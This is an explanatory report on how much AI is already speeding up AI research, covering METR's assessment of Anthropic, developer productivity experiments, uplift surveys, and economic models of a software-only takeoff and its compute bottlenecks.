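More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which measured how the company's agents handled tasks that its researchers actually gave them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If the 50% horizon on this work is about three hours, it is about a thirteenth of the one-working-week horizon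 in METR's latest results.

The gap looks wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' internal figures with horizons he derived from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, he estimated the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The derived horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

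Naam's ratios call for some caution because he compared real work with a figure converted from one index to another, not with a direct measurement by METR. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. If 15% of tasks can't be done by anyone, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon look very short. But there is clearly some gap. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. In its *Notes*, METR also reports finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

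Todd replies that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI failing to improve at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Experts and AI models have both scored more than a thousand conceptual arguments for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Todd extrapolates that AI will match the experts in the first half of 2028. He also cites a benchmark of research taste on which progress sped up around the start of 2026. But these tests need someone to turn judgment into a score, so they may leave out the work that is hardest to measure.

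### How to tell whether the gains carry over

Improvement on messy tasks doesn't prove that gains on clean ones carry over, because a company can train a model directly on legal files or shopkeeping. An AI company could test whether they do by giving a copy of a model much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, then comparing the copy with the original on work such as running a business. If the copy did better, the extra training must have carried over. Wiblin knows of no published experiment that shows how large this effect is, though he suspects that the companies have run some.

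Outsiders can compare growth rates instead, if companies keep publishing how their agents do on real work. Suppose the 50% horizon is three hours on a company's own tasks and 40 hours on METR's. If the company's figure doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours in 15 months, and METR's horizon is a useful guide to real work, with a delay. If it doubles every eight months, it takes two and a half years, and by then METR's horizon will be much further ahead. Naam's comparison points towards the second case, but it covers only four months at one company. The mix of tasks would also have to stay the same for growth rates to be comparable, because employees tend to hand over harder work as AI improves, which could hide real progress.

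Success in a whole job would be stronger evidence than either trend. If METR's staff began to use tests designed by AI, AI would have shown some of the judgment that research requires. Wiblin would become much more confident that AGI is close if the AI-run shops made a profit while competing with humans. One shop could make a profit by luck, so a better test would give successive models the same shop and the same starting money, without training them on shopkeeping in between.

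## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Newman thought this was probably the most important question, though he doubted that outsiders could see the answer. Researchers have since tried to measure both labour uplift, which is how many times faster people do their work because of AI, and the pace of progress, which is how fast AI models improve compared with an earlier period. Uplift should normally be larger. If AI writes a researcher's code in an hour instead of a day, the experiment may still take a week to run. Part of the next model's improvement will also come from a bigger training run, which doesn't depend on how fast anyone works.

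### Experiments with programmers

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to choose at random when people may use it. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, breaking up large projects so that each task would take an hour or two. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

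METR began a second experiment with newer AI tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that it collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first experiment. When they could use AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (about 1.22 times as fast) and the new ones took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

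METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

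A study can greatly underestimate the speedup from AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. In a hypothetical example, AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit and 50% on the tasks they hold back, which make up a third of their work. The overall saving is then 19%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses METR's data, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimates a 20% speedup. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure, so the late-2025 data give little support for a doubling of speed. But no reanalysis can measure how much AI helped the enthusiasts who never signed up.

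Both experiments also concern older AI and people who were not doing AI research. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers about their use of AI around March. The workers reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be true because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, many of which aren't worth much. METR warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The developers in the first experiment were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

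### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and why. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited the researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) has the most detailed list of figures. METR worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. Its researchers held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

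METR's access was limited. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

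| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the errors in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread among benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that changing this assumption can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks.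 It also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, making the company's later progress look too fast. That would be a reason to put the acceleration well below 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are the misleading ones. That would be a reason to keep the 1.9 figure.

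A fairly slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also exaggerate the change, and the public models don't rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic never released, and could date each one by the day most employees got access to it. Mowshowitz reports that the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. These internal models make a single jump a less likely explanation.

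The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. This agrees with Anthropic's April statement about Mythos Preview, which attributed the gains Anthropic could identify to human research. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the true figure is 1.4, the same share gives about 1.3.

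The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. According to Epoch AI, this happened when reasoning models arrived.

Readers can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, among other evidence. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR responded with a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR also wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI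 was speeding up research.

### How fast researchers would have to work

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a simple way to convert labour uplift into a pace of progress. He defines uplift as how much faster a company's employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally happy without AI.

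Suppose someone's work last week would have taken four times as long without AI, but half of that work was making charts nobody would have bothered to draw by hand. Under this strict definition, their uplift is well below four. An uplift of four is worth much more than four times as many employees, because large teams have to divide and coordinate the work.

Greenblatt's conversion has two steps:

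- Research on algorithms goes *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast as before, where *L* is the labour uplift and *C* is experiment compute (the computing power for testing ideas) relative to what the company would otherwise have had.
- About two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If training runs grow as usual, overall progress goes 2/3 × (*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45) + 1/3 times as fast.

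With an uplift of four and no extra experiment compute, algorithms improve a little over twice as fast and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. After Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April 2026, Greenblatt guessed that the company's actual uplift was about 1.55, which under the formula makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's figure was therefore a surprise, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

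Cotra reasoned in the other direction, starting from METR's result:

1. Overall capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows as usual, algorithms have to do all the accelerating. They must improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they used to supply half. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the speedup may be smaller than METR estimated and AI may not have caused all of it.
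2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, and that experiment compute has also grown as usual. The speed of algorithmic progress is then the square root of the labour uplift, so the uplift must be between 2² and 3², or four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If a company keeps hiring at its old rate, AI has to provide more and more uplift just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about ten, though she calls that very uncertain.

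With a tenfold uplift, each researcher would get ten days' work done in a day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, however many people it hired.

The second step is the most sensitive to its assumption. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers have to work 6.3 times as fast if labour and experiments matter equally, which means an exponent of 0.5 for labour. Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would require uplifts of 3.7 and 21 times. Nobody has measured the exponent well enough to exclude either value, so we can infer from a doubling of progress only that the uplift is large.

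Anthropic once assumed that speeding up overall progress required far more uplift. In April it reported that staff put their uplift from Mythos Preview at about four, and that doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40. Redwood Research thought an uplift of about five would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model implied eight. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, though he trusts the formula less for numbers that large. If Anthropic's assumption had been right, METR's finding would mean either that researchers were working dozens of times as fast as they did without AI or that something else had caused most of the acceleration.

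### How fast researchers say they work

Cotra noticed that her estimate of ten was close to what Anthropic's employees reported. In October they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But this figure comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, making employees 12 times as fast without more compute for experiments would make progress nearly three times as fast, at the top of the range METR considered believable. Either the employees overestimated their speed or new ideas had already become much harder to find.

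Anthropic's earlier surveys have similar problems. In one, 16 people estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 made them between 1.3 and 8 times as productive, with an average of about 2.5. METR criticised the survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". By March, the median answer in a survey about Mythos Preview was 4 times. The rise from 2.5 to 4 to 12 suggests that uplift is growing, but the questions and the people answering also changed between surveys.

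Tadepalli gives an example of how someone could honestly overstate how much AI speeds up their work. He reviewed METR's assessment in eight hours and thinks it would have taken him a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speedup on one piece of work, but he wouldn't claim it for his work as a whole. He also suspects that asking for a multiple invites large answers, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more".

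Employees' output may be better evidence than their own reports of how fast they work. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, worked out what the figure might imply for research in a note that gives his own view, not METR's.

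Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, research output then grows by the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase in code raises output to about 2.8 times what it was. He also tried models in which code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved on to other work as coding got easier, so AI must have made coding much faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they must be spending nearly all their time coding, so AI need not have sped up coding as much. The overall uplift stays close to 2.8 in both cases because these differences in coding speed and time spent coding nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold.

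The calculation also bears on Amdahl's law. If half of a researcher's job were a strict bottleneck, extra code would be useless once output had doubled, so people should have stopped at twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so either the bottleneck is looser than that or they are writing a lot of code that does little for research.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. METR employees have used AI to build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. AI may also write longer code for the same function. In METR's first experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the data were sparse. After correcting for this and assuming AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is around 2.5. Putting 2.5 into Greenblatt's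 formula gives a pace of about 1.4, well short of a doubling. That figure covers only help with coding, up to the middle of 2026.

OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs instead of speed. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up progress by only 10% to 12%. By the same reasoning, he calculates that if the uplift were seven, the figure he used in an earlier article about METR's findings, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experiment compute than give up its best AI models. He doubts that people at Anthropic would agree to either.

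The figure of 1.3 may understate the total uplift from AI, because the question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. GPT-5.2, released at the end of 2025, could already write a great deal of code. If it gave researchers an uplift of 1.5, for instance, the newest models would give them about two. Researchers may also find it as hard to say how many chips or colleagues their AI is worth as to estimate their own speed. An uplift of two at OpenAI would still be far below the ten that Cotra inferred for Anthropic.

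### Experiment compute, hiring and the case of DeepMind

Cotra's calculation attributes to labour all the progress that training compute doesn't explain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in experiment compute. He thinks faster growth in experiment compute is extremely likely. If AI makes researchers more productive, each additional chip used for experiments produces more, so a sensible company buys more chips for experiments or moves chips from other uses.

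Suppose Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its usual growth would have given it. Tadepalli calculates from Greenblatt's formula that this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. It would also greatly reduce the uplift needed to explain METR's findings:

| Pace of overall progress | Uplift needed with usual experiment compute | Uplift needed with twice the usual experiment compute |
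|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 times | 12 | 7.1 |

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and including it would raise them all. The first row shows that a sceptic can accept METR's data. If the estimate that includes all developers is right and Anthropic doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, an uplift of 1.3 is enough to explain the data, and Tadepalli derives the same uplift from the OpenAI survey.

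Doubling experiment compute relative to trend is a lot to do in a year, though. Kwa says compute is already tripling every year, and if experiment compute normally grows at that rate, doubling it relative to trend would have required sixfold growth. Anthropic could have shifted some chips from other uses, but running AI agents for its researchers also takes chips. A 50% increase relative to trend is easier to believe, and by Greenblatt's formula it would lower the uplift needed to double the pace from 5.3 to 3.8.

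Hiring has a similar effect. Tadepalli's figure of 98% follows from assuming that researchers who work seven times as fast are equivalent to 49 times as many researchers at normal speed. By that rule, doubling the staff relative to trend has the same effect as making each researcher about 1.4 times as fast. If Anthropic had doubled both its staff and its experiment compute relative to trend, AI would have had to make each person only 2.1 times as fast to double the pace of progress.

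Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, the extra progress would not have happened without AI, so one could reasonably credit all of it to AI. But an estimate of what AI would achieve with a fixed supply of chips should exclude that progress. This second estimate matters more for a software-only takeoff, in which the acceleration has to continue without more hardware.

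Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind as evidence that AI's help with research is not yet deciding which company leads. If it were, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading AI companies, partly because they expected better internal models to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Then DeepMind's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. Its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

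This is suggestive but not strong evidence. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models. Catching up can also be easier than leading, because a follower already knows which approaches work. DeepMind may also have caught up by using more computing power or using it better. If so, that would support his view that compute explains much of recent progress, but it would be little evidence of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers.

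### Data that would separate AI from compute

Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by disclosing how its experiment compute has grown, separately from the compute it uses for training final models and for running AI agents. It wouldn't need to publish absolute amounts, because a monthly index starting at 100 in early 2024 would show whether growth had risen above trend. A second index could do the same for research staff. Anyone could then put both indices into a formula like Greenblatt's to estimate how much of the acceleration might be due to AI rather than to more compute and staff.

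A company could also measure algorithmic progress directly by training small models with this year's methods and last year's, using the same compute for each, and comparing the results. Repeating this with older methods would show whether algorithms are improving faster. Cotra's first step would then be a measurement instead of an inference from AECI. The comparison would miss improvements that appear only in very large models, and it wouldn't show whether AI or people had found the improvements it did detect.

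Finding out whether AI or extra compute better explains the acceleration takes an experiment on the researchers. A company could give some teams the newest model and others a year-old model, and separately give some teams twice the usual experiment compute. If the newest model helped much more than the extra compute did, AI would be the better explanation. Giving some teams both would also test whether AI makes additional experiments more valuable, as Tadepalli assumes. Lines of code would be a poor measure of success, so people who didn't know which team had done the work could instead judge which results should go into the next model.

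METR's second experiment shows what could go wrong. Researchers used to the newest AI may refuse to work without it or save their best ideas until they get it back. Teams also learn from each other, so those with the older model would benefit from discoveries made with the newer one, and the measured difference would be too small. A company racing its competitors would also have to slow some of its own teams. It could reduce this slowdown by running the experiment in the first weeks after a new model is ready, giving some teams access before others so that nobody has to give up a tool they already had.

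## Would faster AI research keep accelerating?

A company whose research now runs at twice its old pace might stay at that pace for years. Or each improvement in its AI might bring the next one sooner, so that progress keeps accelerating. Takeoff speed depends largely on which of these happens. In 2017, when AI could do almost no research, a LessWrong commenter who was unsure how fast takeoff would be listed four findings that would convince them it was fast:

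1. The ability to shift paradigms, meaning to replace a field's basic ideas with better ones, is a general skill and not mainly a matter of being in the right place at the right time.
2. People differ in their ability at economically important tasks mainly because of what they learn by trial and error, and less because of how well they draw on the culture that earlier generations built up.
3. Computers need significantly less information than people to find patterns in research.
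4. The speed of human thought is a significant bottleneck in important research, so that thinking takes 90% of the time.

An AI with a general skill for shifting paradigms could use it repeatedly, whereas nobody can scale up luck. The commenter expected evidence of such a skill to be hard to get, and there is still little of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would work, which is part of the skill. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture also introduced a new construction, but it answered a question people had already posed.

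If people's ability comes mostly from culture, AI has already learned much of it from human writing and might level off near the best human level. If it comes mostly from trial and error, AI could overtake people by practising faster. None of the takeoff models discussed below includes an estimate of this split. AI learns well by trial and error where it gets quick, reliable feedback. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research provides such feedback, because agents can make a change and soon see whether it helps, but that biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

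AI still learns less efficiently from information than people do. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and if present trends continue, people will add new text to the internet too slowly after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace. But the human brain shows that much more efficient learning is possible, so AI has room to improve.

If thinking took 90% of research time, AI that thought instantly would make research ten times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Thinking may take a smaller share of AI research, because a large training run can take three months or more. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and three on training for each model. Even if all nine months were thinking, instant thought would cut the cycle from twelve months to three, which is only four times as fast. Companies can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving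 a model they have already trained, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues don't know how much these methods can reduce the delay.

### When progress speeds itself up

The 2017 list names relevant facts but gives no way to combine them into a takeoff speed. Economists who study innovation have a simple model that does. Applied to AI, it uses the level of software, *A*, and the amount of research labour, *L*. Software improves at the proportional rate

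*c* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice the labour makes progress twice as fast, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast with the same labour.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. The argument for a software-only takeoff begins once AI does all of it:

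1. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. Suppose that *L* therefore rises in proportion to *A*.
2. Putting *A* in place of *L* makes the rate of improvement proportional to *A*^(λ − β).
3. If λ is larger than β, the rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. In other words, the returns to software research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1.
4. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

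| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | 84 months |

After ten doublings, software is about a thousand times better. Progress is then twice as fast as at the start if *r* is 1.2, and half as fast if *r* is 0.8. An *r* slightly above 1 therefore doesn't by itself produce a sudden takeoff. Progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, but how quickly depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, *r* would still be 1.2, but progress would double in speed after five doublings instead of ten.

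Full automation could also bring a large jump in speed, whatever the value of *r*. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do one day of a researcher's work. That would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than existing models.

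Suppose, much more modestly, that automation multiplies research labour by ten, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. Progress immediately becomes 2.5 times as fast, then gradually slows because *r* is only 0.8. Software has to double about 13 times before the pace falls back to its original level. If a doubling took six months before the jump, this takes more than four years, and by then software is about 10,000 times better. Progress can therefore stay faster for years whether *r* is above or below 1.

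The model fails if *r* stays above 1 forever, because it then predicts infinite progress in a finite time. In the table's first row, that would happen after about seven and a half years. In reality, researchers have to solve some problems one after another, chip speeds are limited, and the best ideas eventually run out. If *r* is 1.2 for the first five doublings and then falls to 0.8, progress speeds up by about 40% and then slows again. Someone could accept that *r* is above 1 at the start and still doubt that software alone will lead to superintelligence.

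### Evidence proposed on LessWrong

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, published on 20 January 2026 by a participant in Redwood Research's futurism writing programme, asks three questions about this process. Does extra research labour bring compounding gains? Would a shortage of compute hold the research back? And would researchers run out of good ideas before they reached superintelligence? The post sorts possible evidence for a fast takeoff by strength:

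| Question | Strong evidence | Medium or weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to labour | Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies near their limit. A randomised trial, or a study that separates labour from compute, finds compounding gains. | Medium: companies with less compute keep up through talent. Weak: AI coders bring large speedups, productivity inside AI companies grows exponentially, or start-ups grow faster and faster. |
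| Compute | Universities, or Chinese companies cut off from chips, keep making large contributions to algorithms. Methods from small experiments work in large models. | Weak: conceptual or mathematical work proves particularly useful. |
| Supply of ideas | None expected before takeoff. | Weak: ideas keep coming at the same rate for the same labour, major innovations stay evenly spaced, researchers find new parts of training to improve or borrow methods from other fields, or neuroscience shows that much better algorithms exist. |

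The author rates large speedups from AI coders as weak evidence because research taste will probably be the main constraint once AI does everything. Faster growth at start-ups is also weak evidence, since it could have many other causes. Mathematical work by AI counts only if it doesn't take a great deal of computing power. Steady progress today is weak evidence about the supply of ideas because it doesn't show how hard it will be to find advanced ideas that nobody has looked for yet. An example of a well-timed innovation would be a breakthrough in 2027 as large as GPT-3 or the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

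The most immediate sign that *r* exceeds 1 would be algorithms improving faster and faster at the leading companies. But the author warned that this wouldn't show how much was due to labour and how much to compute for experiments. Ten months later, people were arguing about this question at Anthropic. The author expected some evidence within a year and reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. Vladimir Nesov objected that takeoff may depend on an ability people can't scale up, which would make most of these signs less useful.

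By December 2026 nobody had observed the strong evidence about labour, because chip supplies were still growing for the companies that matter most. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. Researchers have therefore never seen what happens to AI progress when labour keeps growing and compute doesn't. METR's randomised experiments measured how quickly programmers finished tasks, so they don't show whether faster research compounds.

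### Estimates of the returns to research

Without an experiment, researchers have to estimate *r* from history. When progress is steady, growth in labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. A common method, as Tom Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), is therefore to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the research that went into it.

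Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, so software efficiency doubles about 2.6 times a year. That rate is one possible numerator for *r*. With it, *r* would be about 1.3 if research input doubled twice a year, but less than 0.9 if it doubled three times. A moderate error in counting researchers could therefore change the answer from acceleration to slowdown.

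Erdil and colleagues (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that dividing growth rates probably overestimates returns substantially even for computer chess, the field where they had the best data. Their own estimate for chess was 0.825, but it wasn't statistically distinguishable from 1. For software more generally, their median estimates were above 1, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises them as about 1.25. Erdil and colleagues called their conclusions tentative.

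Estimates for AI research are a little higher but just as uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would gradually slow down. Ho and Whitfill concluded that experiments would be the best way to make progress on the question.

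Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly software would improve if the central estimates held. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and AI would improve as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and assumes that *r* stays constant while software becomes about 500 times better.

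The true value could differ for several reasons, which Chan and colleagues list:

- Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so the estimates may credit software with gains that needed larger training runs. Correcting this would lower *r*.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools. Including them would raise it.
- Better AI researchers may be worth more than their number suggests, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. This would also make acceleration more likely.
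- Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published in each field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped, and the error could go either way.
- Economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, not on growth that is many times faster.

Davidson has looked more closely at the problem of larger training runs. Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning they help large models much more than small ones. In one of his invented examples, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient for a small model and 4 times as efficient for one trained with 100,000 times as much compute. A company that found the method early and then scaled up would record the larger gain. During a software-only takeoff, compute would hardly grow, so gains from new methods would be closer to the smaller figure.

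Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because AI companies probably compare new algorithms with fairly recent ones. Suppose a company trains one model in 2025 and another in 2026 with three times the compute, and that the old algorithms would need ten times the 2025 compute to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10/3, or about 3.3. To correct it, the company would train a model with the new algorithms and only the 2025 amount of compute. Davidson supposes that the old algorithms would need 2.5 times that amount to match this model, which makes the corrected gain 2.5.

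The numbers are made up, but they show that a small correction can matter when *r* is close to 1. On the logarithmic scale that growth rates use, 2.5 is about a quarter smaller than 3.3. If every year's gain shrank by that much, the average estimate of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's data would fall from about 1.39 to 1.06. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed for this correction.

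*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds the earlier evidence inconclusive but still recommends preparing for an *r* high enough to sustain acceleration. This is reasonable because the central estimates mostly favour acceleration, though the data can't rule out that it won't be sustained.

### Whether compute would hold research back

All these calculations assume that AI researchers can keep working without more chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for acceleration changes if they can't. It depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution:

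- If labour replaces compute easily (an elasticity above 1), the condition is the same as before, and λ has to exceed β.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but less than it would if compute grew too. λ multiplied by labour's share of the research effort then has to exceed β.
- If labour replaces compute poorly (an elasticity below 1), adding labour eventually makes almost no difference. Progress can then accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if that were so, a fixed staff of humans would be enough to cause an explosion.

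Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research has an elasticity of exactly 1 and a labour share of 0.55. Under it, *r* would have to be above about 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to keep accelerating. Only the top of Ho and Whitfill's range of central estimates is that high. If their estimates reflect labour and compute growing together, the average of 1.39 corresponds to only 0.76 for labour alone, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

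The most uncertain point is how large experiments have to be to be useful. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-only explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. If AI found a series of methods in small experiments that worked equally well at full scale, that would be good evidence that compute is less of an obstacle.

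Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. According to figures the company published, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

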